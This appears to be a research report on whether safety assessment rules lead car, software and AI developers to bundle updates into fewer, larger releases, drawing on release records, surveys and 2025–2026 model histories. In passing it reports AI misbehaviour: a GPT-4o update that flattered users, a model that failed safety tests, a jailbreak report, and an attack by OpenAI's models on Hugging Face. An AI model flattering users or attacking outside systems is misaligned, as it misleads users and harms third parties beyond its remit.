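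RDW still monitors the cars in use and, for now, requires monthly reports instead of yearly ones. The cost of these reports doesn't depend on how many updates Tesla releases, so it gives Tesla no reason to release less often. Soon after a parliamentary debate in June, RDW reported about 24 million kilometres of Dutch driving without any relevant incidents. This is mildly reassuring, but a system several times as dangerous as ordinary drivers could easily have produced the same record. Western Europe has very roughly five road deaths per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary drivers would on average cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance.

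### China's falling counts

China has far more updates to count. The China Passenger Car Association, an industry body, publishes a monthly count of the functions that carmakers add or improve over the air. The count began at 936 for November 2025, according to ChinaEVHome's *China Auto Industry OTA 936 Features in Nov*, and the association later revised that figure to 954. The count more than doubled by January, then fell for three months in a row.

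The fall in updates followed a tightening of the rules. The February 2025 notice had been in force for almost a year when a mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, along with a recommended standard on recalls carried out by software update, according to GII Korea. This sequence does not by itself show that the mandatory standard made carmakers update less.

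The table splits the counts between new-entrant brands, such as Nio, Li Auto and XPeng, and all other brands. The March split is an estimate that assumes joint-venture and premium brands updated about 40 functions, as they did in most other months.

| Month | All brands | New-entrant brands | All other brands |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 936 | 177 | 759 |
| December 2025 | 1,257 | 216 | 1,041 |
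| January 2026 | 2,003 | 839 | 1,164 |
| February 2026 | 1,229 | 243 | 986 |
| March 2026 | 993 | about 250 | about 740 |
| April 2026 | 774 | 36 | 738 |

January, the first month of the mandatory standard, had the highest monthly count. ChinaEVHome's *China Auto OTA Updates Hit 1,229 in Feb as Pace Moderates* attributes this to a wave of updates before the Lunar New Year holiday, followed by a pause. A fall measured from January therefore mostly reflects the end of a seasonal rush. Between November and April the count fell by only 162 functions, of which new-entrant brands accounted for 141 and all other brands for 21. The standard applied to both groups, so it doesn't convincingly explain a fall that was largely confined to the new entrants.

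The new entrants' fall needs a different explanation. ChinaEVHome's *China Sees 774 Vehicle OTA Updates in April* reports that some of these brands did batch updates, replacing frequent small ones with major releases on a longer cycle, to lower development costs and reduce the risk to the car's systems. Neither reason refers to regulation, although development costs could include testing and documenting each update. Only one new entrant, Firefly, updated its cars in April, and a single large release by Li Auto or XPeng the following month could have reversed the fall.

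Carmakers may also be losing interest in adding features. J.D. Power's *智能化创新指数持续攀升，功能表现指数四年首降，智能化竞争进入新阶段* (2026), a survey of new-car owners in China, found that scores for how well in-car technology works fell for the first time in four years. Unstable or inaccurate operation made up 48% of complaints, and the firm concluded that competing on the number of features had reached its limits. A carmaker that agreed would ship fewer functions whatever the rules. Later counts will be even harder to interpret because car sales in August 2026 were down 24%, according to MarkLines' *CPCA Monthly Report*, and a campaign of inspections began the same month, too late to have affected the figures above.

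The longer record gives less support to the idea that regulation suppressed updates. The number of updated functions rose 36.7% in 2025, although the February 2025 notice applied for most of that year. However, according to the association's summary in GMT8 Press' *In December, a total of 27 brands pushed OTA* (2026), the industry was working "under regulatory constraints" and updates to driving functions were more restrained. Their share of the total fell by 2.8%. If that is a relative fall, the number of driving updates still rose by about a third. If it means percentage points, the number may have barely risen, and the permit rules might have had some effect on the updates they cover.

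The association sorts its counts by type of function, so researchers could test whether permits deter updates. They could compare driving functions, many of which need a permit, with entertainment apps, most of which need only a filing, before and after February 2025. If permits do deter updates, updates to driving functions should have slowed relative to updates to entertainment apps.

### Functions per release

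If carmakers were batching, they would ship fewer releases with more functions in each. Even a clear fall in the total number of functions wouldn't be evidence of this, because a carmaker that ships twenty functions in one update adds as many to the total as one that ships them in twenty updates.

Chinese brands other than the new entrants released 518 OTA versions in 2025, 66.6% more than in 2024, and updated 73% more functions, according to yearly totals in ChinaEVHome's *China Sees 1,257 Vehicle OTA Feature Updates in December*. Each version therefore carried about 4% more functions on average than the year before (1.73 ÷ 1.666), so any batching in this group was slight.

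Foreign-linked brands, by contrast, shipped smaller updates more often in 2025, the first year of stricter rules. Joint ventures between foreign and Chinese carmakers released 59 versions, up 126.9%, which implies 26 in 2024. Premium brands released 22, up from 20. Together, the two groups went from 46 versions to 81, a rise of 76%, while the number of functions they updated rose 31.6%, so the average version updated about a quarter fewer functions.

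The joint ventures started from a very low base, and some were only beginning to sell cars that could receive such updates. Their growth shows that other pressures, such as catching up with Chinese rivals, could easily outweigh the cost of complying with the new rules, but it doesn't show that this cost was low.

The yearly totals don't include the number of versions released by the new entrants, for whom the reported move to bundled releases would matter most. They do show that the new entrants' slowdown began before the mandatory standard took effect. If functions rose 36.7% across the industry and 73% among other Chinese brands in 2025, the new entrants' functions must have grown by less than the average, or fallen, that year.

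Versions are a rough measure of releases too, since a carmaker may send the same software to ten models and count it once or ten times. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that BYD's two main model ranges received about 200 updates in 2025. In China that year, Tesla released 16, Toyota 8 and Volkswagen 5. BYD sells many more models than Tesla, which probably explains a good part of the difference between them. But Toyota and Volkswagen also have many models, and they released far fewer updates than BYD under the same Chinese rules.

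## Studies of software teams: approval, release size and failures

Records on medical devices and cars rarely link a failure to the size of the release that caused it. Makers of ordinary software often can, because they log changes to their code and the failures that follow. Many also require someone outside the team to approve a change before customers get it. Their experience therefore helps show whether outside approval makes releases less frequent and whether larger releases fail more often.

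### Approval by people outside the team

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google, surveys people who build and run software. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), almost 1,000 people reported how often they released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, and how long they took to recover from a failure. They also estimated their change failure rate, the percentage of changes that degraded the service and needed a fix.

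DORA sorted the answers into four groups. The "elite" group released several times a day, and the "low" group between once a month and once every six months. The low group typically reported a change failure rate of 46–60%, while the other three groups all reported 0–15%. Teams that released between once a week and once a month reported the same range as teams that released several times a day, so the failure rate didn't rise steadily as releases became rarer.

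Respondents who needed a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes) to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the low group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Its data did support the hypothesis that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often and more of those releases fail.

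This is close to the worry about AI assessments, but the survey has two weaknesses as evidence. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and DORA used release frequency to form the groups, so a "low performer" is partly a team that releases rarely. A 2018 book by DORA's researchers looked at the measures separately. As quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, it found that outside approval was correlated with less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the failure rate. Forrester's *The New Change Management* likewise found no link between sending every change to a board and the failure rate. The evidence that approval makes releases less frequent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them fail more often.

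Cause and effect could also run the other way, with failures leading to heavier approval. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes how this nearly happened at OANDA, a currency-trading company. After a fault cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds, senior managers wanted a more complicated approval process and a separate testing team. An investigation found that the automated tests had caught the bug, but staff had ignored the tests because they raised so many false alarms. The engineers persuaded management to improve the tests instead.

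Skill is another possible explanation. A team with good automated tests can release often and fail rarely, without either causing the other.

Change boards seldom reject anything. sysdesign-wiki cites a review of about a million changes by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in which boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw. Some firms' boards didn't reject a single change in 2019. A board that approves everything may still reduce risk, because a team that expects a review may fix problems beforehand, though the site argues that such a board can't be filtering out risk. Almost 96% of the FDA's decisions on device submissions are favourable too. DORA makes a better objection, that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects. An AI safety assessment that tests the finished model should be less prone to this problem than a committee reading a description.

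How clear the approval process is may matter as well as how demanding it is. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group. This fits the concern that AI companies may hold changes back when they can't tell which ones need a new assessment.

### AI coding tools and larger changes

DORA's later surveys asked about AI coding tools. According to Google Cloud, a 25% increase in AI adoption in the 2024 survey was associated with 3.4% better code quality and 3.1% faster code review, but also with 7.2% lower stability and 1.5% lower throughput, a measure of how quickly and often teams deliver software.

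Laura Tacho of the software company DX, quoted by InfoQ (2024), suggested that the trouble came from the larger changes people using AI seemed to make, rather than from "garbage code". This was her interpretation, not a survey measurement. It is plausible because, in the order-quantity model, faster progress makes each release larger even if the cost of assessing it stays the same. However, a large code change is not the same as a large release, since a team can ship large changes one at a time.

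DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 responses, found that AI adoption was by then associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. Teams seem to have learned to ship AI-written code faster, but not yet safely. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the pattern may have changed again.

### Firefox's switch to six-week releases

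Firefox allows a before-and-after comparison that doesn't depend on people's estimates. Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year until March 2011, then switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google Chrome. In *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015), Khomh, Adams and colleagues compared crash reports, and the bugs linked to them, from 2010 and 2011. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues studied 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012.

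| Measure | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-related bugs reported per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Crashes per day | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Typical running time before a crash | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Median time to fix a bug after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half, for almost every version | Under half, for every version |
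| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests used | Almost 1,100 for Firefox 4 | 270 for Firefox 5; 100 for Firefox 12 |
| People recorded as testers | 6,010 | 105 |

In the first two rows, releasing more often seems not to have changed the total number of faults. That would make sense if bugs come with code changes, however a company groups them into releases. But most of the "slow" releases were small, so this wasn't really a comparison of large releases with small ones. Of the 25 public versions in the crash data from before the switch, 23 were minor updates, which came about four weeks apart.

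The shorter running time before a crash is hard to interpret. One Mozilla engineer blamed other projects that happened to start around the same time, while another suspected the merging of many parallel projects. The fall in the share of bugs fixed is easier to explain, because Mozilla fixed easy bugs quickly and moved hard ones to later releases.

The testing figures are better evidence about the fixed work each release requires. Mozilla had to test areas where old faults tended to return for every release, however small. When releases became more frequent, Mozilla narrowed its testing to the riskiest areas. A Mozilla engineer told Mäntylä and colleagues that the team "had to cut the fat", and considered the narrower focus a strength because testers could examine a few areas in depth. The engineer also said that Mozilla now often heard about problems only after release, which in effect made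 early adopters into testers.

The fall in the number of testers overstates the drop in testing, because Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers and automated some of the work. But the researchers still found a fall in the number of different tests per day when they adjusted for the time between releases and the project's age.

An AI developer could respond to a fixed assessment cost in the same way, by releasing as often as before and testing less each time. A law that prescribes the tests would prevent this, but would also give the developer more reason to combine changes into fewer, larger releases.

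Firefox also shows that a long review needn't make releases infrequent. Each version took at least 18 weeks to pass through three testing stages, with roughly 100,000, one million and ten million users. Mozilla could still release every six weeks because it tested several versions at once. Some business customers found this pace too fast, so Mozilla gave them a version it would support for 54 weeks, which meant they got about a year's new features in one step.

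### Failure counts at Facebook

Savor and colleagues counted failures at Facebook from 2008 to 2014, while its engineering staff grew about twentyfold. On the trend line, an extra 1,000 deployments a month went with only 0.4 more critical failures, 1.3 more of medium priority and 6.1 more of low priority. (A deployment here is a code change that a developer sends out for release.)

The average deployment changed 92 lines of code, and the researchers left out any that changed more than 2,000. Their figures show that a company can make a great many small changes with few serious failures, but not how much worse large changes would have been. About 5% of Facebook's engineers worked on the tools that made this possible, an expense that would be harder for a small company to bear.

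Facebook's phone apps are a closer parallel to AI models, because many changes go out together and the company can rarely recall a version. Over four years, Facebook went from releasing its Android app every eight weeks to releasing it every week, and the shorter cycle didn't appear to affect the crash rate (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016, *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook*).

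Facebook released its iPhone app every two weeks, and Apple reviewed each version before release. Rossi and colleagues list such reviews among the things that can limit how often a company updates a phone app. Apple's review may therefore explain part of the difference from Android, but Facebook still released about 26 iPhone versions a year.

Long gaps between releases can also lower quality by making developers rush to meet the deadline. Facebook's developers hurried to add code on the last day before each release closed to new changes, and releases with more last-day code needed more corrections. The researchers suggest that developers rush less when missing a deadline means waiting one week instead of two. If an AI company released only twice a year, its teams would have a much stronger reason to rush unfinished work into the upcoming model.

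The clearest case of an outside rule causing batching comes from OANDA. It updated its own trading system continuously, but it also supplied the system to several large banks whose policies didn't allow continuous updates. Each release to the banks contained thousands of changes and needed much more testing, and the banks' customers waited many months for fixes to bugs that the banks considered minor. When a release failed, the cause was much harder to find, and developers had to return to code they had written several versions earlier. This account comes from people who worked on the system and includes no failure counts, but both sets of customers used the same underlying software.

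### Why small releases are easier to trace and undo

Instagram was releasing new server code 30 to 50 times a day when it described its system in *Continuous Deployment at Instagram*. One advantage it gives is that new errors are easier to trace, since engineers have only a few recent changes to search.

Engineers who have a list of the changes in a large release can also find the one that caused a fault in relatively few tests. If the release has 1,000 changes, they can test a version with only the first 500, then keep halving the range. This takes about ten tests, compared with three for a release of eight changes. The method works only if the fault appears reliably. If two changes cause it together, the search finds only the later one.

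Undoing a large release wastes more work than undoing a small one. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of a fault serious enough to force the team to withdraw the release containing it. If the team ships 50 changes separately, it will withdraw an average of half a change. If it ships them together, there is about a 40% chance that it will have to withdraw all 50, for an average of about 20 withdrawn changes, nearly all of them sound.

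Batching doesn't change the expected number of faulty changes in this example, but a large release will still fail more often than a small one because it contains more changes. A higher failure rate per release in the DORA results is therefore not evidence that batching creates more faults. The main drawbacks of batching in this example are slower repairs and the loss of good changes.

### Where a trained model differs

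Approval should affect how often AI companies release models much as it affects software teams, because the effect depends more on the delay and paperwork than on the product. A company can also roll back a model that it runs on its own computers, such as GPT-4o, but it cannot roll back copies that others have downloaded or undo harm that users have already suffered.

AI developers may also take longer to notice a fault. Facebook's app sends the company a report whenever it crashes, and Facebook checks the app's stability as it offers a new Android version to 20%, then 50%, then all of its users over three days. A chatbot that flatters people produces no crash report, and some users may like the flattery, so a three-day rollout could easily miss this kind of fault. A rare but catastrophic misuse would probably not show up in so short a trial either.

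Fault tracing also works well for the software around a model. If a chatbot starts behaving badly after its developer changes the system prompt, adds a search tool and adjusts a filter, the developer can reverse these changes one at a time to find the cause.

Training a model differs from editing code because one run adjusts billions of numbers together. The same run can make a model better at spreadsheets, more flattering and less willing to refuse dangerous requests, with no list of edits to show which adjustment had which effect. The developer can look for the cause by training the model again without some of the new data or feedback, but each attempt takes time and computing power. The changes may also interact, as OpenAI suspected they had in GPT-4o.

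Smaller training steps still help, because developers have fewer changes to investigate. But even a short training run can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and users may notice little difference after a long one. The number of changes or lines of code roughly indicates the size of a software release, but developers have to judge the size of a training step by measuring changes in what the model can do and how it behaves.

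## What AI release records show

OpenAI and Anthropic have released flagship models more often since mid-2025, as the EU, California and the US government were introducing their assessment rules. Batching updates would have made releases less frequent. But AI progress sped up over roughly the same years, which could have hidden an effect of the rules.

### New models since 2023

The first table lists new models at the top of each company's public range. It also includes cheaper models that beat all the company's earlier models by at least two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. It leaves out variants of existing models and updates that kept the old name. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, and from Google's developer changelog. The release dates of Anthropic's latest models are inferred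 from the retirement dates in its *Model deprecations*, because the company sets a new model's earliest retirement date one year after release.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | Claude 1 (14 March), Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 November) | PaLM 2 (17 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 December) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 September), o1 (17 December) | Claude 3 Opus (29 February), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (9 April), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 December) |
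| January–July 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March) |
| August–December 2025 | GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (13 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
| January–May 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April), Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) |
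| June–November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | Claude Fable 5 (9 June), Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September), Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 August), Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini 4 Argon (by late October), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) |

The median interval between these releases over the whole period was 75 days at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At Google, it was 118 days up to September 2026. The second table groups OpenAI's and Anthropic's intervals by the date of the later release.

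| Date of the later release | Rule that had recently taken effect | OpenAI's median | Anthropic's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to July 2025 | None | 109 days | 116 days |
| August–December 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | 98 days | 56 days |
| January–May 2026 | California's SB 53 | 49 days | 70 days |
| June–November 2026 | US order on government review | 75 days | 69 days |

Each of the last three rows contains only three intervals per company, so one unusual gap can change a median a lot. Even so, neither company slowed down after the EU duties began on 2 August 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 three days after that date, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it. Releasing these models before 2 August would have given the companies until August 2027 to comply. The launch dates may have been hard to move, but a company that expected the duties to be very expensive would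 have had good reason to try.

The results for SB 53 are mixed, with shorter intervals between releases at OpenAI and longer ones at Anthropic. Many Claude models may fall below the law's computing threshold anyway.

OpenAI's median interval between releases rose from 49 days to 75 after the June 2026 order, but two of the three intervals since then include a delay with a known cause. GPT-5.6 had to wait for the government, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own safety tests. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace and was trying to recover from an attack by its models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

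The table leaves out Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which belong to the tier below Fable, although Opus 5 scored within a point of Fable 5. Including both would cut Anthropic's median interval since June from 69 days to 39.

Google's gaps are more uneven, at 238 days before Gemini 3 Pro, 93 before Gemini 3.1 Pro, 175 before Gemini 3.7 Flash and 20 before Gemini 3.8 Flash. In May 2026 Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and was already using it internally, according to *Gemini 3.5 Pro and Flash*, a blog post by the vendor WaveSpeed. By 3 September the model hadn't appeared in Google's changelog, and Gemini 4 came out in the autumn. Google may have saved finished work for a bigger release, which would be batching, or the model may have been disappointing.

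### Updates and related models

OpenAI seems to have shipped fewer of its changes as updates, the opposite of what companies should do if assessing a new model is expensive and updating an old one is cheap. It listed six updates to how GPT-4o responded from August 2024 to April 2025, with a median of 57 days between them, but only five comparable updates to its everyday chat models in the following 18 months. The most recent, in October 2026, made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for some users, according to Releasebot's copy of the company's notices, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

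OpenAI may now give a new version number, such as GPT-5.1, to some changes it would once have shipped as updates to GPT-4o. It may also have become more careful after April 2025, when it had to withdraw the sixth GPT-4o update.

Companies also release closely related models separately. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon on 10, 12 and 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Anthropic could have released its three models together by holding Opus 5.5 for 15 days. A high fixed cost per release would have made that attractive, unless one assessment covered the whole family, as the EU Code sometimes allows. OpenAI released three sizes of GPT-5.6 on the same day but returned to separate dates later in the year.

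### Faster progress can hide an effect

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

In the order-quantity model, progress that is 14/6 times as fast shortens the best interval between releases by about a third. If new rules had also doubled the cost of each assessment, the best interval would still have been about 7% shorter than before, and anyone looking only at release dates would have concluded that the rules had no effect. Rising sales would shorten the interval further.

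More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because the best public score rises earlier when a company divides the same improvement among more releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for this by drawing a line between successive record scores instead of treating each as a sudden jump. Progress still accelerated on three of its four measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics.

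The gain per release is more informative than release dates alone. OpenAI's flagship gained an average of 4.2 points per release from GPT-4o to GPT-5, compared with 1.8 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's average fell from 4.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.1 to 3.0 between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5. Part of the fall reflects the one-off jump that came with reasoning models, and many of the scores are uncertain by two or three points. Still, the gains did not grow, which they would have done if companies had been saving up more work for each release.

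A long gap between releases doesn't reliably mean a large improvement either. Google's flagship gained 9.0 points in the 48 days before Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.4 points in the 238 days before Gemini 3 Pro.

Other counts, which use different rules for what to include, also show that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up their releases. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, included more of the cheaper models and found that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35. He attributes part of the change to companies no longer saving everything for a yearly flagship. If he is right, they were batching in 2023 and 2024, before the assessment laws, and batched less once the laws existed.

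SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) left out small version changes and still found that Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly release rate and OpenAI had more than doubled its rate. Google's rate was flat until 2026, and Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025. All four companies faced similar laws, so something else must explain most of the difference between them. SwiftAlerts suggests that AI tools may be helping OpenAI and Anthropic build their next models, but notes that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern.

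### Delays in the EU and UK

Comparing the same release in different places isolates the effect of regulation better. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, did this in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* for 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared when each model became available in the US, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

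Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The most notable case was Claude 3 Opus. While it was the highest-scoring model in the world, European users had to wait 71 days longer than Americans to use it through Anthropic's web app, though European developers could build on it from the first day. UK users never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

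GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and UK separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Most of these 56 involved data protection law, particularly rules on training models with personal data. Nine of the 68 had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Meta said it withheld a Llama model that could handle images, audio and video because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*.

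Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that regulators had clarified the rules and that the companies had become commercial businesses with experienced compliance teams. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should consider such delays when designing AI rules.

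The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models were in effect for only ten months of the data, and the EU couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

These figures measure delay and don't show whether companies batched improvements into larger releases. If Anthropic saved up six months of improvements and released them everywhere on the same day, the study would record no delay. If a company skipped two versions in Europe and then released the third there, Europeans would get a larger change at once even though the company hadn't changed its global schedule. As with Tesla, finding batching would require counting the versions released in each region and measuring how much each one changed.

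The study shows that a company facing costs in one region can delay a model there and release it on time elsewhere. The EU's assessment duties might therefore lead to fewer, larger releases in Europe without affecting American users. A company that wants to launch everywhere on the same day would have to wait for the slowest assessment to finish.

### Models withheld or withdrawn in 2026

Companies and the US government held back several important models in 2026 for reasons other than batching. Some of these cases resemble batching because fewer models reached the public and the next one was a bigger step.

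Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, at least six weeks before the company announced the model to the public, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic then gave the model only to trusted organisations because it had advanced skills for cyberattacks. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which Anthropic released alongside a restricted model called Mythos 5 on 9 June, 105 days after its staff began using Mythos Preview.

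This delay followed from a safety finding. A fixed assessment cost doesn't explain it well, because Anthropic assessed and released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 during the same months. The delay still contributed to a large step between public releases. Fable 5 scored almost 5 points above Opus 4.8, which had come out only 12 days earlier. Anthropic's own staff had moved towards Fable 5's level much sooner.

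Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded it had to switch both models off for everyone. Officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They were apparently reacting to a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

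Safety may have been the motive, but the decision was at the government's discretion. Transformer points out that it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and that the administration's poor relationship with Anthropic makes its motives hard to judge. The order came after the release, so it involved no assessment cost, but the risk of another order could still affect future releases. If officials are more likely to object to a big jump in capability, the risk grows with the size of the jump, which gives companies a reason to release in smaller steps. If officials might object to any release, the risk acts more like a fixed cost.

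9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* reported that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a limited group later in June, about two months after GPT-5.5. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote on 29 June that the model was waiting for government approval. OpenAI began the wider release on 9 July. The delay was again due to government discretion, but it was short. A similar two-week wait for every new model would give developers little reason to batch releases.

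GPT-6 Astra also went to a limited group first, on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, while OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI restricted those abilities because Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Staged access let OpenAI release most of the model without waiting for every part to be safe to share.

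The last case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September after it fell short in safety tests. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, on 26 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. The public therefore went 75 days without a new Astra model and probably received two rounds of improvements at once. Batching has the same effect on users, but here OpenAI had planned a release in between and cancelled it because of what the assessment found, so cheaper assessments would not have prevented the delay.

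The reasons reported for these five delays do not include the fixed cost of an assessment. That is only weak evidence against an effect, because a company that postpones a small improvement to save on testing has no reason to announce it. Such decisions would not appear in public records unless employees described them or regulators asked when each model was ready.

### Previews, point versions and "not a frontier model"

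A company can also avoid part of the assessment cost by labeling a release as a type that needs less safety reporting. It can then ship on its usual schedule without batching updates.

In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get its own system card, OpenAI's name for a safety report. Epoch AI's scores partly support that description. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, well below the 142.7 of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. But it was 8 points above the latest scored version of GPT-4o, a large step for anyone switching from that model. When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it wrote that the model had gone through its standard safety evaluations, and it published the results on a new website, the Safety Evaluations Hub. Classifying GPT-4.1 as non-frontier shortened and delayed the public report, but that doesn't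 show that OpenAI tested the model less.

Google gave a different reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. An executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. That label is harder to defend on grounds of capability, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index when it came out. Google published a card about three weeks after the release and didn't call the model stable until 17 June, 84 days after the public first got it.

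Gemini 3 Pro never had a stable release. Google released it as a preview in November 2025 and shut it down 111 days later, after replacing it with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a law exempted previews, a company could release and retire a flagship model without a full assessment. It is unclear whether the EU's rules exempt any previews, because what counts as placing a model on the market is not fully settled.

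Companies don't seem to have adopted these labels in response to the new laws. The disputes over GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came before the EU duties began, when companies published safety reports mostly under voluntary commitments. Google kept using the preview label for its main models until early 2026, then released Gemini 3.5 Flash and its successors as finished products. If it had been using previews to avoid the EU's rules, it would have done the opposite.

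Version numbers are an even worse guide to step size. OpenAI's flagship gained 11 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all through point versions, but only 2.6 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Treating every point version as a minor update would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that year. OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-6.2, so it doesn't treat a point version as exempt.

### A small update that passed its checks

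In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The update had looked minor when it was released. It kept the model's name, and OpenAI's notice of 25 April described "subtle changes to the way it responds" and better problem-solving in science and mathematics.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI wrote that its offline tests before release generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured flattery.

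A longer assessment that repeated the same kinds of test might not have caught the problem. Giving more weight to the expert testers' doubts, or adding one test for flattery, might have caught it at little extra cost. The case is therefore a stronger argument for choosing the right checks than for putting every small update through a full assessment, which it supports only weakly.

It is also a reason to be cautious about holding updates back. If OpenAI had saved the change for its next flagship, GPT-5, users would have received it 104 days later as part of a much larger release. They would have been spared the flattery in April. But if OpenAI's tests had still missed the flattery in August, staff would have had more trouble tracing its cause, and undoing the change would have meant withdrawing GPT-5.

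## Whether fewer, larger releases weaken the safety case for gradual deployment

OpenAI expects three benefits from deploying gradually: it learns from how people use each model, society gets time to adapt, and it can apply lessons from each model to make the next one safer. Fewer, larger releases don't affect these benefits equally, so a developer that moves from monthly to quarterly releases could lose much of one and very little of another.

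### Learning from use

Batching changes into larger releases delays what a developer learns from users. If a developer finishes a change at the end of every month but releases only every third month, the three changes in each release have waited two months, one month and no time, so users find their faults a month later on average. Those faults are also harder to trace to a particular change because all three arrive together.

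But a developer can also release too often to learn much. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, whereas its partners took months to study how people might misuse GPT-2. If a problem takes six weeks to show up, a developer that releases monthly will ship the next model before it knows about the problem. With quarterly releases, it would have about six weeks before the next release to act on what it found.

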